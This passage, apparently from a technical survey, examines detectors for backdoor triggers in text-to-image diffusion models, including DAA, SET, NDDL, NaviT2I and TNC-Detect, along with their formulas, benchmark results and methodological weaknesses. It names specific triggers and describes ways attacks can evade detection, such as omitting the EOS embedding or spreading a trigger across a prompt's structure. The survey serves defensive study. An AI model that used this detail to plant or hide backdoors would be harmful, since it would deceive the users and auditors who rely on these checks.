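Another invented example has only two tokens, "dog" with a state of 0.4 and EOS with a state of 0.6, and the weight between them is 0.5. The state of "dog" changes at a rate of −0.4 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = −0.3. Without the coupling, the rate would be −0.4, so the link to EOS slows its decline. The EOS state changes at a rate of −6 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −6.1, almost entirely because of its large γ.

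DAA-S solves the equation numerically and then proceeds much like DAA-I. At each step, it subtracts the mean change in the other tokens' states from the change in the EOS token's state, then sums the differences over t = 1 to 6. Unlike the Frobenius norm in DAA-I, these changes can be negative. DAA-S flags a prompt if the total is at or below 0.00150.

The coupling can therefore separate two prompts whose maps change at the same speeds but resemble one another in different ways. DAA-S improves modestly on DAA-I, raising average AUROC from 86.2% to 87.7% and average F1 from 74.6% to 79.5%. When Wang and colleagues varied c from 0.5 to 10, average AUROC ranged from 84.8% to 87.7%. They did not try c = 0, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the coupling and how much from replacing the norm with a state. They also appear to have chosen c and γ by their results on the test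 prompts, because the scores in those comparisons match the main results exactly. That would make the main results slightly too favourable.

The paper includes a proof that the system is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that the states approach zero from any starting point. The proof follows the quantity V = XᵀX, the sum of the squared states. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = Xᵀ(F + Fᵀ)X + cXᵀ(A + Aᵀ)X

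The first term is negative whenever any state is nonzero, because every γ is negative. The second term is never positive, because the coupling only evens out differences between the states. V therefore keeps shrinking.

This shows that the equation is well behaved and that its solutions stay bounded, but not that DAA-S can detect triggers. The proof applies equally to benign and triggered prompts, and it would still hold if the similarities between maps were random. Experiments are needed to show whether the two groups' scores differ.

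### Results on the five attacks

Wang and colleagues tested DAA on their own benchmark, whose test set has new triggers but no new attack methods. They made the benign prompts by removing the triggers from the triggered prompts, so both groups describe the same subjects and a detector cannot score well just by detecting differences in topic.

| Attack | DAA-I F1 (%) | DAA-I AUROC (%) | DAA-S F1 (%) | DAA-S AUROC (%) |
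|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.7 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | 95.2 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 99.5 |
| EvilEdit | 75.3 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| IBA | 56.7 | 95.1 | 66.7 | 97.5 |
| BadT2I (object version) | 50.0 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Average | 74.57 | 86.17 | 79.49 | 87.67 |

The improvement on EvilEdit over FTT and CDA, which had AUROCs of 57% and 64%, shows that the EOS token's speed carries information that the averaged maps do not. On BadT2I, DAA-S had an F1 of 60.5%, lower than the 66.7% that a detector would get on a balanced test by flagging every prompt. The AUROC of DAA-S on this attack, 61.26%, is also too low for any threshold to make it useful.

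DAA's lead over the older detectors also depends on the metric. DAA-S beats FTT by 38 percentage points on average F1 but by fewer than eight on average AUROC. FTT kept its old threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted DAA's thresholds on examples of all five attacks. On IBA, DAA-I's AUROC is only one point higher than FTT's (95.1% against 94.1%), but its F1 is 56.7% against FTT's 0.7%, so most of the F1 gap on that attack must come from the threshold.

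How DAA-S measures the distance between maps also affects which attacks it can detect. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the Frobenius norm with SSIM, an index that compares the local structure of two images. AUROC rose from 80.2% to 85.6% on EvilEdit and from 61.3% to 71.2% on BadT2I, the two attacks that change a single object. But it fell from 97.5% to 83.4% on IBA and from 99.8% to 92.3% on Rickrolling. They kept the Frobenius norm because its average AUROC was higher, though a defender worried mainly about swapped objects might prefer SSIM.

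In the journal version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report slightly lower averages over six attacks, with an F1 of 79.27% and an AUROC of 86.27%. The project's code page, *DAA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lists the additional attack as PersonBA. If the scores for the other five did not change, DAA-S had an AUROC of about 79% on PersonBA, roughly the same as on EvilEdit.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, by Li and colleagues, independently tested DAA on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The average AUROC was similar to the original paper's, at 86.0% for DAA-S and 79.5% for DAA-I, but the results for individual attacks were very different. For DAA-S, the AUROC on BadT2I was 97.3%, 36 points higher than in the original paper. It was 82.0% on VillanDiffusion and 78.3% on IBA, compared with above 97% for both in the original paper.

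The BadT2I result may come from testing a different version of the attack. Li and colleagues inserted the trigger into random captions and described the attack as not tied to specific text, which fits the patch or style version better than the object version. A different version would not explain the lower scores on VillanDiffusion and IBA. In the same test, DAA-S classified only 48.6% of IBA prompts correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Its threshold therefore failed on IBA, even though some signal remained.

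Wang and colleagues also found that DAA-S gave nearly the same results with anywhere from 10 to 200 denoising steps. They then moved text encoders containing a Rickrolling backdoor into two related models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision V6, and tested the detector without refitting it. DAA-S stayed above 90% on both F1 and AUROC, and DAA-I stayed above 80%.

Longer Rickrolling prompts were easier to detect, with scores near 100% for prompts of 60 tokens or more. The paper suggests that a trigger needs a stronger effect to override a longer prompt. That explanation is reasonable for Rickrolling, which has to suppress every other word, but it gives little reason to expect that longer EvilEdit prompts would also be easier to detect.

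### Testing other tokens and transfer between attacks

To check that the EOS token matters, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with other tokens. The table gives the average AUROC over the five attacks.

| Token measured | DAA-I AUROC (%) | DAA-S AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 86.17 | 87.67 |
| Beginning token | 66.87 | 64.34 |
| Average of all tokens | 63.68 | 68.20 |

The average over all tokens is a poor signal, so a trigger evidently does more than speed up or slow down attention in general. This is good evidence for the observation about the EOS token, but it does not confirm the proposed reason, because EOS could differ from the other tokens in several ways. Attackers can also exploit this observation. Wang and colleagues left the EOS embedding out of EvilEdit's calculation, which lowered DAA's AUROC by three to four points.

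In another experiment, they fitted the detector on one attack and tested it on all five. DAA-S did best when fitted on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, with average AUROCs of 90.26% and 90.27%, both higher than the 87.67% it reached when fitted on all five. When fitted on EvilEdit, IBA or BadT2I, DAA-S did worse than DAA-I, whose results depended much less on which attack was used for fitting. DAA-I performed poorly on BadT2I whichever attack it was fitted on.

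Fitting DAA means choosing the first step, the number of steps and the threshold. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, these results show only that a good window of steps for one attack usually suits another. A threshold set on one attack may still not work on another, which was FTT's problem on IBA. Like FTT and CDA, DAA needs triggered examples of known attacks to set its threshold.

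### Stopping a prompt before the image exists

The model produces attention maps as it generates the image, so the software can calculate the score after the first few steps and stop the run if the prompt looks suspicious. The latent is still mostly noise then, and the decoder has not produced any pixels. Wang and colleagues count five denoising steps for DAA-I and six for DAA-S, although their printed formulas use at least one more. DAA took roughly a tenth as long per prompt as FTT and CDA. If the prompt passes, the software can continue from the same latent instead of starting over.

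Stopping this early is possible only because the maps settle so quickly. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that maps from the fifth step already indicate whether the finished image will show an object properly. But the choice of steps matters. On the prompts used for fitting, DAA-S had an F1 of 83.5% with its chosen window, but only 0.03% with a window of the same length that started two steps later. The signal may not have vanished, since flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 67%. More likely, the scores shifted while the threshold stayed the same. Either way, a defender who moves the window needs to reset the threshold.

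Later papers report different results on whether the early steps are the most useful for detection. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues also got their best results from the first five steps, using a different measure of cross-attention. But in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, Li and colleagues combined attention with the latent and the predicted noise, and found steps 16 to 30 the most useful and steps 1 to 15 the least. They suggest that the trigger has not yet had enough effect in the early steps.

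Their comparison used BadT2I, the attack on which DAA performs worst in its own benchmark. Some backdoors may become visible only after the image's layout has formed. If so, a detector that stops after six steps would miss them even with a well-chosen threshold.

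## Detectors that learn only from ordinary prompts

FTT, CDA and DAA need triggered prompts from known attacks to set their thresholds, but benign-only detectors do not. GrainPS, for example, uses a simple threshold on pairs of words. Two methods from 2026, SET and NDDL, train a small neural network to model the normal response.

### Why ordinary prompts can be enough

The general technique is one-class classification. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes its aim as learning a model of "normality" and treating departures from it as anomalies. The technique works without examples of attacks because the defender can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary prompts alone. If 20 out of 1,000 ordinary prompts score above a threshold, the detector will wrongly flag about 2% of similar prompts in use, and the defender can adjust the threshold until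 that rate is tolerable. The defender cannot estimate from ordinary prompts how many triggered prompts will get through, and has to assume that any trigger pushes the model's response outside the normal range.

The defender does not need a clean copy of the model, because ordinary prompts do not activate the backdoor when run through the suspect model. But these prompts must resemble the ones users will send. A detector fitted on short photo captions might flag a prompt that is a long list of art styles only because it looks nothing like a caption.

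How well the approach works also depends on what the detector measures. Ruff and colleagues trained networks on one of ten image classes and tested whether they could detect the other nine as anomalies. With the version of their method that SET later adopted, the AUROC was between 85.8% and 99.6% on handwritten digits, but only between 49.5% and 75.6% on small colour photographs. Neither training set contained anomalies. The network had learned to represent the differences between digits, but often not those between photographs.

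### SET: disturbing the attention

FTT and DAA read the attention maps as the model produces them. SET, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, instead disturbs the attention and measures how much the output changes. They took the idea from detectors that scale an image classifier's input pixels or parameters and check whether its prediction stays the same.

SET multiplies the cross-attention scores, S = QKᵀ/√d, by a factor λ before the softmax turns them into weights:

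R_λ = softmax(λS)V

When λ is 1, the output stays the same. A smaller λ brings the scores closer together, which spreads the weight at each location more evenly across the tokens, while a larger λ moves the scores apart until the token with the highest score gets almost all the weight. SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with one location and two tokens. The tokens have scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, which are single numbers here. As λ changes, the output changes at the rate

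dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

Suppose v₁ − v₂ = 1. If the scores differ by 1, the weights at λ = 1 are 0.731 and 0.269, and the rate is 0.197. If the scores differ by 4, one token has 0.982 of the weight, and the rate is 0.071. A dominant token can therefore make the output less sensitive to scaling, because the other token has little weight left to lose. But a very small gap between the scores also gives a low rate (0.050 for a gap of 0.2), and the rate peaks at a gap of about 1.5. A trigger that strengthens one token could raise or lower the sensitivity, depending on how strong that token was before.

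The same case also shows why scaling in both directions helps. The table uses v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0 with the smallest and largest of SET's factors.

| Score gap | Output at λ = 1 | Rate at λ = 1 | Shift at λ = 0.2 | Shift at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.181 | +0.269 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.071 | −0.292 | +0.018 |

When one token dominates, a large λ hardly shifts the output, but a small λ shifts it more than when the tokens are evenly matched. The two shifts together distinguish the cases better than either alone.

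For full-sized layers, Li and colleagues prove that the average squared shift over a group of prompts is approximately

D(λ) ≈ Γ(λ − 1)²

when λ is close to 1. Γ is the group's average squared sensitivity to scaling. If Γ differs between benign and triggered prompts, the two average curves separate as soon as λ moves away from 1. The theorem does not predict which curve will be higher.

It also gives little reason to expect that SET will work. It assumes that the two values of Γ differ, without deriving this from any property of backdoors. It holds only near λ = 1, while SET's factors are far from 1, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also concerns averages, which can differ even when the two groups overlap too much for a detector to separate them. The better evidence comes from plots for models with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and IBA backdoors, in which the shifts for benign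 and triggered prompts followed visibly different paths over the denoising steps.

### Fitting a sphere around the benign responses

To score a prompt, SET runs the first five denoising steps once without scaling and once with each of the five scaling factors. In each run, it records the output of the cross-attention layers that work on a 16 by 16 grid in the U-Net's "down" blocks, which shrink the latent, and "up" blocks, which enlarge it. SET then computes the mean squared difference between the scaled and unscaled outputs for each factor, step and layer, which gives 25 numbers per layer. It also scales the self-attention layers, where locations in the image attend to one another, but doesn't measure their output. Classifying a prompt appears to require six short runs, or 30 denoising steps in total.

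SET then standardises the numbers using their means and standard deviations over the benign prompts. A small network, the encoder g_θ, compresses them into a shorter vector z. The centre c of the sphere is the mean of the benign vectors, recalculated after SET discards the few that lie farthest away. With c fixed, training adjusts the encoder and the radius R to minimise

R² + (1/νN) Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

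where N is the number of benign prompts. The R² term rewards a small sphere, and the sum penalises benign prompts that fall outside it.

The setting ν determines how the two terms balance. Suppose N is 1,000 and ν is 0.05 (an invented value), so νN is 50. Reducing R² by 0.01 lowers the first term by 0.01 and adds 0.01/50 to the penalty for each prompt outside the sphere. With 20 prompts outside, the penalty rises by only 0.004, so the sphere shrinks. With 80 outside, it rises by 0.016, so the sphere grows. The two terms balance when about 50 prompts, or 5% of the total, are outside. Ruff and colleagues proved in general that ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the sphere. It therefore works as a target for the false-alarm rate, although the rate on new prompts may be higher because the encoder has learned to pull the training prompts inwards.

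SET flags a new prompt if

‖z − c‖² > R²

The encoder could minimise this objective perfectly by sending every prompt, benign or triggered, to the point c, with a radius of zero. Ruff and colleagues call this weakness hypersphere collapse. They showed that it can happen if training can move the centre, or if the network contains bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the method's first problem. Li and colleagues keep the centre fixed during training but do not say whether their encoder has bias terms.

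### SET's results

Li and colleagues tested SET on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from MS-COCO and used 1,000 benign captions to fit the sphere. The table compares SET with DAA-S, which performed best on average among the older detectors in this test.

| Attack | SET AUROC (%) | SET accuracy (%) | DAA-S AUROC (%) | DAA-S accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
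| VillanDiffusion | 99.6 | 96.9 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| BadT2I | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| EvilEdit | 83.4 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.0 |
| IBA | 92.9 | 64.9 | 78.3 | 48.6 |
| Average | 95.1 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 78.3 |

The most notable result is SET's AUROC of 92.9% on IBA, an attack trained to leave few traces in the attention maps. No other detector in the comparison exceeded 78.3% on it. Disturbing the attention seems to expose signs of the backdoor that don't show in the undisturbed maps.

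However, SET's accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%. If the scores for benign and backdoored prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 85% at this AUROC. The learned radius was evidently poorly placed for IBA, even though Li and colleagues present it as an improvement on thresholds set by hand. Fitting the radius to benign prompts can control false alarms, but it can't ensure that the boundary excludes an attack the detector has never seen.

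The EvilEdit figures have a different problem. The benign prompts were random captions, while the triggered prompts all came from captions about cats, with "cat" changed to "beautiful cat". A detector could have scored above chance just by distinguishing cat prompts from other captions. The DAA benchmark avoids this problem because its benign and triggered prompts describe the same subjects.

### Choosing settings without seeing an attack

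Li and colleagues also varied SET's settings one at a time. The results raise doubts about whether a defender could reproduce the headline scores. The table shows the effect of the number of benign prompts used to fit the sphere.

| Benign prompts | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 37.8 | 54.9 |
| 800 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 84.8 |
| 1,200 | 44.5 | 62.1 |
| 1,500 | 70.1 | 74.7 |

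With 200 extra ordinary prompts, the AUROC of a previously excellent detector fell to 44.5%, which is worse than guessing. GrainPS's threshold, by comparison, was nearly the same with ten captions as with ten thousand.

Li and colleagues suggest that too few prompts describe normal behaviour poorly and that too many enlarge the benign region by adding variety. This does not explain why the AUROC rose again at 1,500 prompts. A larger region alone also should not push the AUROC below 50%, since AUROC does not depend on where the boundary lies. More likely, training is unstable and the encoder learns something different each time. Ruff and colleagues did see more variation with small training sets. When they trained the soft-boundary version on 780 pictures of stop signs, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points over ten runs. But the swings in the table are far larger than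 that, and the table reports no repeated runs.

The other settings matter as much. Without self-attention scaling, the AUROC fell to 33.8%. It was 34.3% with only factors below 1 and 77.6% with only factors above 1. Measuring only the down blocks gave 57.9%, and measuring only the up blocks gave 56.0%. Measuring both gave 95.1%, but adding the middle block lowered this to 64.7%. Across all eighteen variants, the average AUROC was 48.5%, and the best was more than 17 points below the default. Some variants removed a part that SET plausibly needs, so a drop was expected, but changing the number of reference prompts doesn't remove any such part.

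The lowest figure, 14.3%, came from measuring at the first denoising step. It means that in about 86% of pairs, the triggered prompt was closer to the centre of the sphere than the benign one. The two groups were well separated, but in the wrong direction, because a one-class detector treats closeness to the centre as a sign of safety. A defender with no triggered prompts could not know that the scores needed reversing.

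SET is fitted without triggered prompts, but Li and colleagues appear to have used them to choose its settings. The default settings' scores in the ablation are identical to the five-attack averages in the main results, so the researchers seem to have compared settings on the test prompts. A defender who copies the published settings has to assume they suit a new model and a new attack, and has no triggered prompts to check this with.

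Other uses of anomaly detection face the same difficulty. Ruff and colleagues tried two values of the setting ν and reported whichever gave the better result. The training loss is a poor guide, because detection can be poor even when the loss is low (*Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, 2023). In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) judge that existing methods for choosing settings without labels have limited benefit. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets and averaged each tunable method's results over several settings instead of reporting the best. By this measure, detectors built on deep networks did worse than many older, simpler ones, largely because they were so sensitive to their settings.

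Artificial anomalies may partly solve this problem. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) studies how to choose detectors for unusual machine sounds when no recordings of faults are available. Choosing by how much the scores of normal sounds varied improved on a random choice by 2.4 percentage points, and using artificial anomalies helped more. A defender could make artificial anomalies by planting backdoors in copies of the suspect model, then keep the settings that detect them. The method would then depend to some extent on known attacks again, but only for choosing the settings.

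### NDDL: predicting the next step

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, Li and colleagues (a different team from SET's) try to predict the model's behaviour without disturbing it. Their method, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), summarises the model's state at each denoising step and learns from benign prompts how one summary leads to the next. It flags a prompt as suspicious if the model departs from the prediction.

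The idea came from two observations. For 1,000 benign prompts, the amount of change from step to step followed a similar course whatever the prompt described. When Li and colleagues added triggers to 500 prompts, the model's path moved away from its path for the original prompts. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding any word to a prompt changes the image and therefore the path, and Li and colleagues did not compare the triggers with harmless additions.

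The summary r_t combines twelve measurements from three sources:

| Source | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Concentration of attention, complexity of the maps, weight on each token, disagreement between attention heads |
| Latent image | Size, change since the last step, change in direction, share of coarse and fine detail |
| Predicted noise | Size, spread of values, change since the last step, share of coarse and fine detail |

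Most of these measurements produce several numbers, such as one for each channel of the latent. The attention measurements come from the first cross-attention layer. One of them, the effective rank, is close to 1 when all the tokens' maps have the same shape, so NDDL can detect the assimilation that FTT tests for. Another records the weight on each token, which makes the attention part of the summary much longer than the others. NDDL divides each part by the square root of its length so that attention does not outweigh the latent and the noise.

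A network G_θ receives the current summary and the step number and predicts the change to the next summary:

r̂_{t+1} = r_t + G_θ(r_t, t)

Training on benign prompts minimises the squared error of these predictions. For a new prompt, NDDL computes the error at each step,

E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where d is the length of the summary. It divides part of the run into short windows, averages the error within each window, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score:

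S = maxᵢ (average of E_t over window i)

Li and colleagues used windows of five steps, so steps 16 to 30 make three windows. Suppose the average errors in these windows are 0.8, 2.0 and 0.9. The score is then 2.0, whereas averaging over all fifteen steps would give 1.23 and partly hide the disturbance in the middle window.

To set the threshold, NDDL computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores of a separate group of benign prompts. It flags a prompt if

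S > μ + mσ

where the defender chooses m. If the benign scores followed a bell curve, m = 2 would wrongly flag about 2.3% of ordinary prompts and m = 3 about 0.13%. But a score that is the highest of several averages tends to have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so the real rates may be higher. A defender can check this by counting how many benign prompts exceed the threshold.

### When a prediction error reveals a trigger

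Li and colleagues support the method with a bound on the prediction error. Suppose that a benign run follows a rule F_t, so that r_{t+1} = F_t(r_t), and that a trigger adds a disturbance δ_t at each step. Suppose also that the network's prediction is never further than η_t from the rule. The error on a benign prompt is then at most η_t. On a triggered prompt, the error is the disturbance plus the network's own mistake. At worst, the mistake cancels η_t of the disturbance, which leaves

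R_t ≥ ‖δ_t‖ − η_t

where R_t is the length of the error vector at step t. If η_t is 0.2 and the disturbance has length 0.5, a benign error is at most 0.2 and a triggered error at least 0.3, so a threshold between them separates the two. With a disturbance of 0.3, the lower bound is only 0.1 and the ranges may overlap. The bound guarantees separation only when the disturbance is more than twice as large as the network's worst mistake.

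This argument has two gaps. It assumes that the network predicts the normal rule equally well in the unfamiliar states that a trigger produces, although it was trained only on benign ones. It also assumes that the trigger disturbs the rule at all, rather than moving the model onto a different but normal path. EvilEdit is the hard case because its triggered prompts affect the U-Net much as an ordinary prompt for the target would, so δ_t should be close to zero.

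### NDDL's results

Li and colleagues tested NDDL on 1,000 benign and 1,000 triggered prompts from DiffusionDB for each attack. Two of the attacks, MasqLoRA and STEBA, are newer than the five in the DAA benchmark. MasqLoRA hides the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, and STEBA plants backdoors faster. STEBA and STEDF, the strongest competing detector in the comparison, both come from *STEDiff* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a detection rate of up to 99.8% for STEDF. The table gives accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

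| Attack | NDDL accuracy (%) | STEDF accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| EvilEdit | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| MasqLoRA | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Rickrolling | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| STEBA | 96.8 | 89.3 |

NDDL's lead is small except on STEBA. It did about as well on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, with accuracies between 97.2% and 98.7%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net, it detected Rickrolling with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I, a detector based on neuron activations. NDDL's detection score can also help locate the trigger, because it should fall when the defender replaces the trigger's words.

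The 98.5% on EvilEdit is hard to reconcile with how that attack works. The edit may be less exact than its design suggests, and a small mismatch could grow into a visible one over many steps. The triggered prompts all contained "beautiful cat", so they may also have differed from the benign ones in subject. A test on ordinary prompts about cats, and about whatever the backdoor draws in their place, would help decide between these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report one. The older detectors also did far better on EvilEdit here than in SET's comparison, which suggests that this test was easier.

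NDDL's AUROCs add little information to its accuracies, because the two differ by at most 0.2 points in each of the table's five tests. AUROC is normally higher than accuracy when a detector gives graded scores. Calculating AUROC from the yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores would produce figures this close.

Li and colleagues used BadT2I to find out which parts of the method matter.

| Part of the summary used | Accuracy (%) |
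|---|---|
| Attention | 63.5 |
| Latent | 59.5 |
| Noise | 58.7 |
| Latent and noise | 73.6 |
| Attention and noise | 84.5 |
| Attention and latent | 89.8 |
| All three | 99.0 |

A detector using any one source does little better than guessing, but one using all three makes almost no mistakes. Li and colleagues conclude that the three sources carry complementary information. The network may also be learning how the sources relate, since it receives the whole summary as input and can learn which changes in the latent normally follow a given pattern of attention. A trigger could break that relationship even if each source looks normal on its own. This would also explain why both of the better pairs include attention. The latent and the noise are already closely linked, because the software computes each new latent from the predicted noise.

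Accuracy was lowest when Li and colleagues scored prompts by the raw change between steps, higher when they added the prediction network, and highest when they also gave the network the step number. Windows of a few steps worked better than single steps or the whole run. Accuracy varied little with the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, ranging from 97.7% to 99.0% across four common ones.

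Because NDDL works best in steps 16 to 30, a service that uses it must complete more than half of a 50-step run before it can reject a prompt. Waiting longer does not help, probably because ordinary prompts differ more from one another late in the run, which makes a trigger's effect harder to see.

The evidence on tuning is better for NDDL than for SET. Li and colleagues report ablations on only one attack, but NDDL also scored above 96% on the other four. If they used the same settings throughout, those settings worked on attacks that were not used to choose them. However, they did not vary the number of benign prompts, a change that badly hurt SET. They also did not test NDDL on IBA, so it is unknown whether it can detect a trigger that consists only of sentence structure.

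## Detectors that read neuron activations, predicted noise or output images

Besides attention maps, a defender can record a diffusion model's neuron activations, the noise it predicts at each step and its finished images. Researchers have built detectors that use each of these. Of these three, only the activations require access to the model's weights.

### NaviT2I: masking one token at a time

Removing a trigger from a prompt switches off the backdoor, so it should change the model's internal state much more than removing an ordinary word, which usually changes the picture a little. Zhai and colleagues built a detector called NaviT2I on this idea, in the same paper that tested whether triggers dominate the rest of the prompt. *NaviDet* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version.

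In a test of trigger dominance, masking the trigger changed the proportion of strongly active neurons more than masking a word in a benign prompt did. The difference was largest in the first denoising steps. It was smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit than for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

NaviT2I therefore uses only the first step. In support of this choice, Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered prompt and its clean version partway through a 50-step run. The finished image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt covered fewer steps. They also prove that, for any two prompts c and c′,

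‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ_t²)))

where σ_t is the noise level at step t and α is a constant that reflects how loosely prompts and images are linked. The exponential factor is 0.61 when σ_t is 1, 0.14 when it is 0.5 and about 0.000004 when it is 0.2. Late in the run, then, the prompt makes almost no difference to the predicted noise. The bound does not show that a trigger should stand out in the first step, since it treats all pairs of prompts alike. It also describes an idealised model that has learned a finite set of images perfectly.

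To score a prompt c, NaviT2I replaces each token in turn with a padding token, skipping common words such as "the". It runs one denoising step for each altered prompt c_k, from the same starting noise as for c. It then takes the mean absolute difference between each layer's outputs for c and c_k, and sums these differences over the layers to get δ(c, c_k). In convolutional layers, it averages each channel over the image before comparing.

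A word that carries much of the prompt's meaning will change the activations a great deal when it disappears, even in a clean model. NaviT2I allows for this by dividing by the change in the prompt's embedding:

V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖₂

where T is the text encoder. The prompt's score compares the largest of these values with the typical ones:

S(c) = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ leaves out every value at or above the 75th percentile, so that the trigger does not raise the average it is compared with.

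Suppose a benign prompt has six content words with values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The 75th percentile is 1.175, so V′ contains the four lowest values. Their mean is 1.0, and the score is 1.4. If the last word were a trigger with a value of 4.0, V′ would stay the same and the score would rise to 4.0.

NaviT2I sets its threshold from clean prompts using the same rule as NDDL, with a multiplier of 1.2. If the clean scores were normally distributed, this threshold would wrongly flag about 11.5% of ordinary prompts, which is a high rate for a public service.

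### NaviT2I's results and its blind spot

Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,000 MS-COCO captions per attack, half of which contained a trigger. For EvilEdit, both halves mentioned cats, so the detector could not score well by recognising the subject, which was possible in SET's test.

| Attack | Trigger | What changes | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
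| Rickrolling | Look-alike character | Whole image | 99.9 | 91.2 |
| Rickrolling (style version) | Look-alike character | Style | 99.8 | 91.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | "kitty" | Whole image | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | Whole image | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| BadT2I (patch version) | Invisible character | Part of the image | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| BadT2I (patch version) | "I like this photo." | Part of the image | 89.7 | 79.2 |
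| Personalization | "* car" | One object | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | One object | 85.5 | 71.7 |

NaviT2I's average AUROC was 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for CDA, the best of the older detectors in this test. NaviT2I did well on style changes and patches, which leave most of the prompt's influence intact, because it does not rely on the trigger suppressing the other words.

Accuracy is lower than AUROC throughout, largely because of the threshold. When Zhai and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.5, accuracy on the first Rickrolling attack rose to 93.5%, so many of the errors there must have been false alarms. But accuracy on EvilEdit dropped to 66.8% because more triggered prompts went undetected, so no single threshold suits both attacks.

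The method's other settings matter little, in contrast to SET's. Four ways of computing the average in the score gave mean AUROCs between 96.0% and 96.3%. The choice of layers did affect results on individual attacks. Using only the down blocks lowered AUROC on BadT2I to 75.9% but raised it on EvilEdit to 88.3%. Using only the middle block had the opposite effect, giving 96.6% on BadT2I and 76.3% on EvilEdit. Zhai and colleagues use all the layers, which gave the best average over the three attacks they tried (94.1%), but the attention layers alone did almost as well (94.0%). The same threshold also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with captions from another collection for most of the attacks. Its average accuracy there was 88.3%, only a point lower than in the main test.

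NaviT2I should fail when no single word stands out. Its score is a ratio between words, so a trigger that depends equally on all of them would raise both the top and the bottom of the ratio. IBA's trigger is nearly of this kind, because masking any content word in "The child at table drew on big paper" breaks the required order of parts of speech and should switch the backdoor off. Every word would then look equally important. Zhai and colleagues tried several attacks designed to evade the detector, but did not test a trigger of this kind. The lower score for "I like this photo." suggests that spreading a trigger over several words makes detection harder.

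### Backdoor Sentinel: comparing noise predictions at neighbouring steps

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind T2IShield) consider an outside auditor who cannot obtain the model's weights, such as a government agency or a platform that offers access to many companies' models. The company that runs the model instead gives the auditor a log of the noise the model predicted at each step, along with 500 clean prompts for comparison. A company might still refuse, because such logs could help someone copy the model. Wang and colleagues suggest processing the logs inside sealed hardware that releases only the verdict, but they have not built this.

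Their detector, TNC-Detect, compares each noise prediction with the one at the neighbouring step:

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two predictions. For an ordinary prompt, this difference changes across the steps in a similar way on each run. Wang and colleagues found that triggered prompts produced spikes at certain steps, which they attribute to the backdoor changing how the image normally develops and moving it towards the target.

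The auditor computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC_t over the clean prompts, separately for each step. The obvious rule would be to flag a prompt if it exceeds μ_t + 3σ_t at any step. Clean prompts would rarely exceed this limit at any one step, but over 30 steps the chance could reach 4%. A limit of 6σ would avoid these false alarms but miss weaker spikes. TNC-Detect therefore uses a boundary that varies from step to step:

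τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

The multiplier k_t is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most and 6 at the step where they vary least, and it changes linearly in between. For example, if the largest standard deviation is 0.010 and the smallest is 0.002, the boundary is 0.025 above the mean at the step with the most variation and 0.012 above it at the step with the least.

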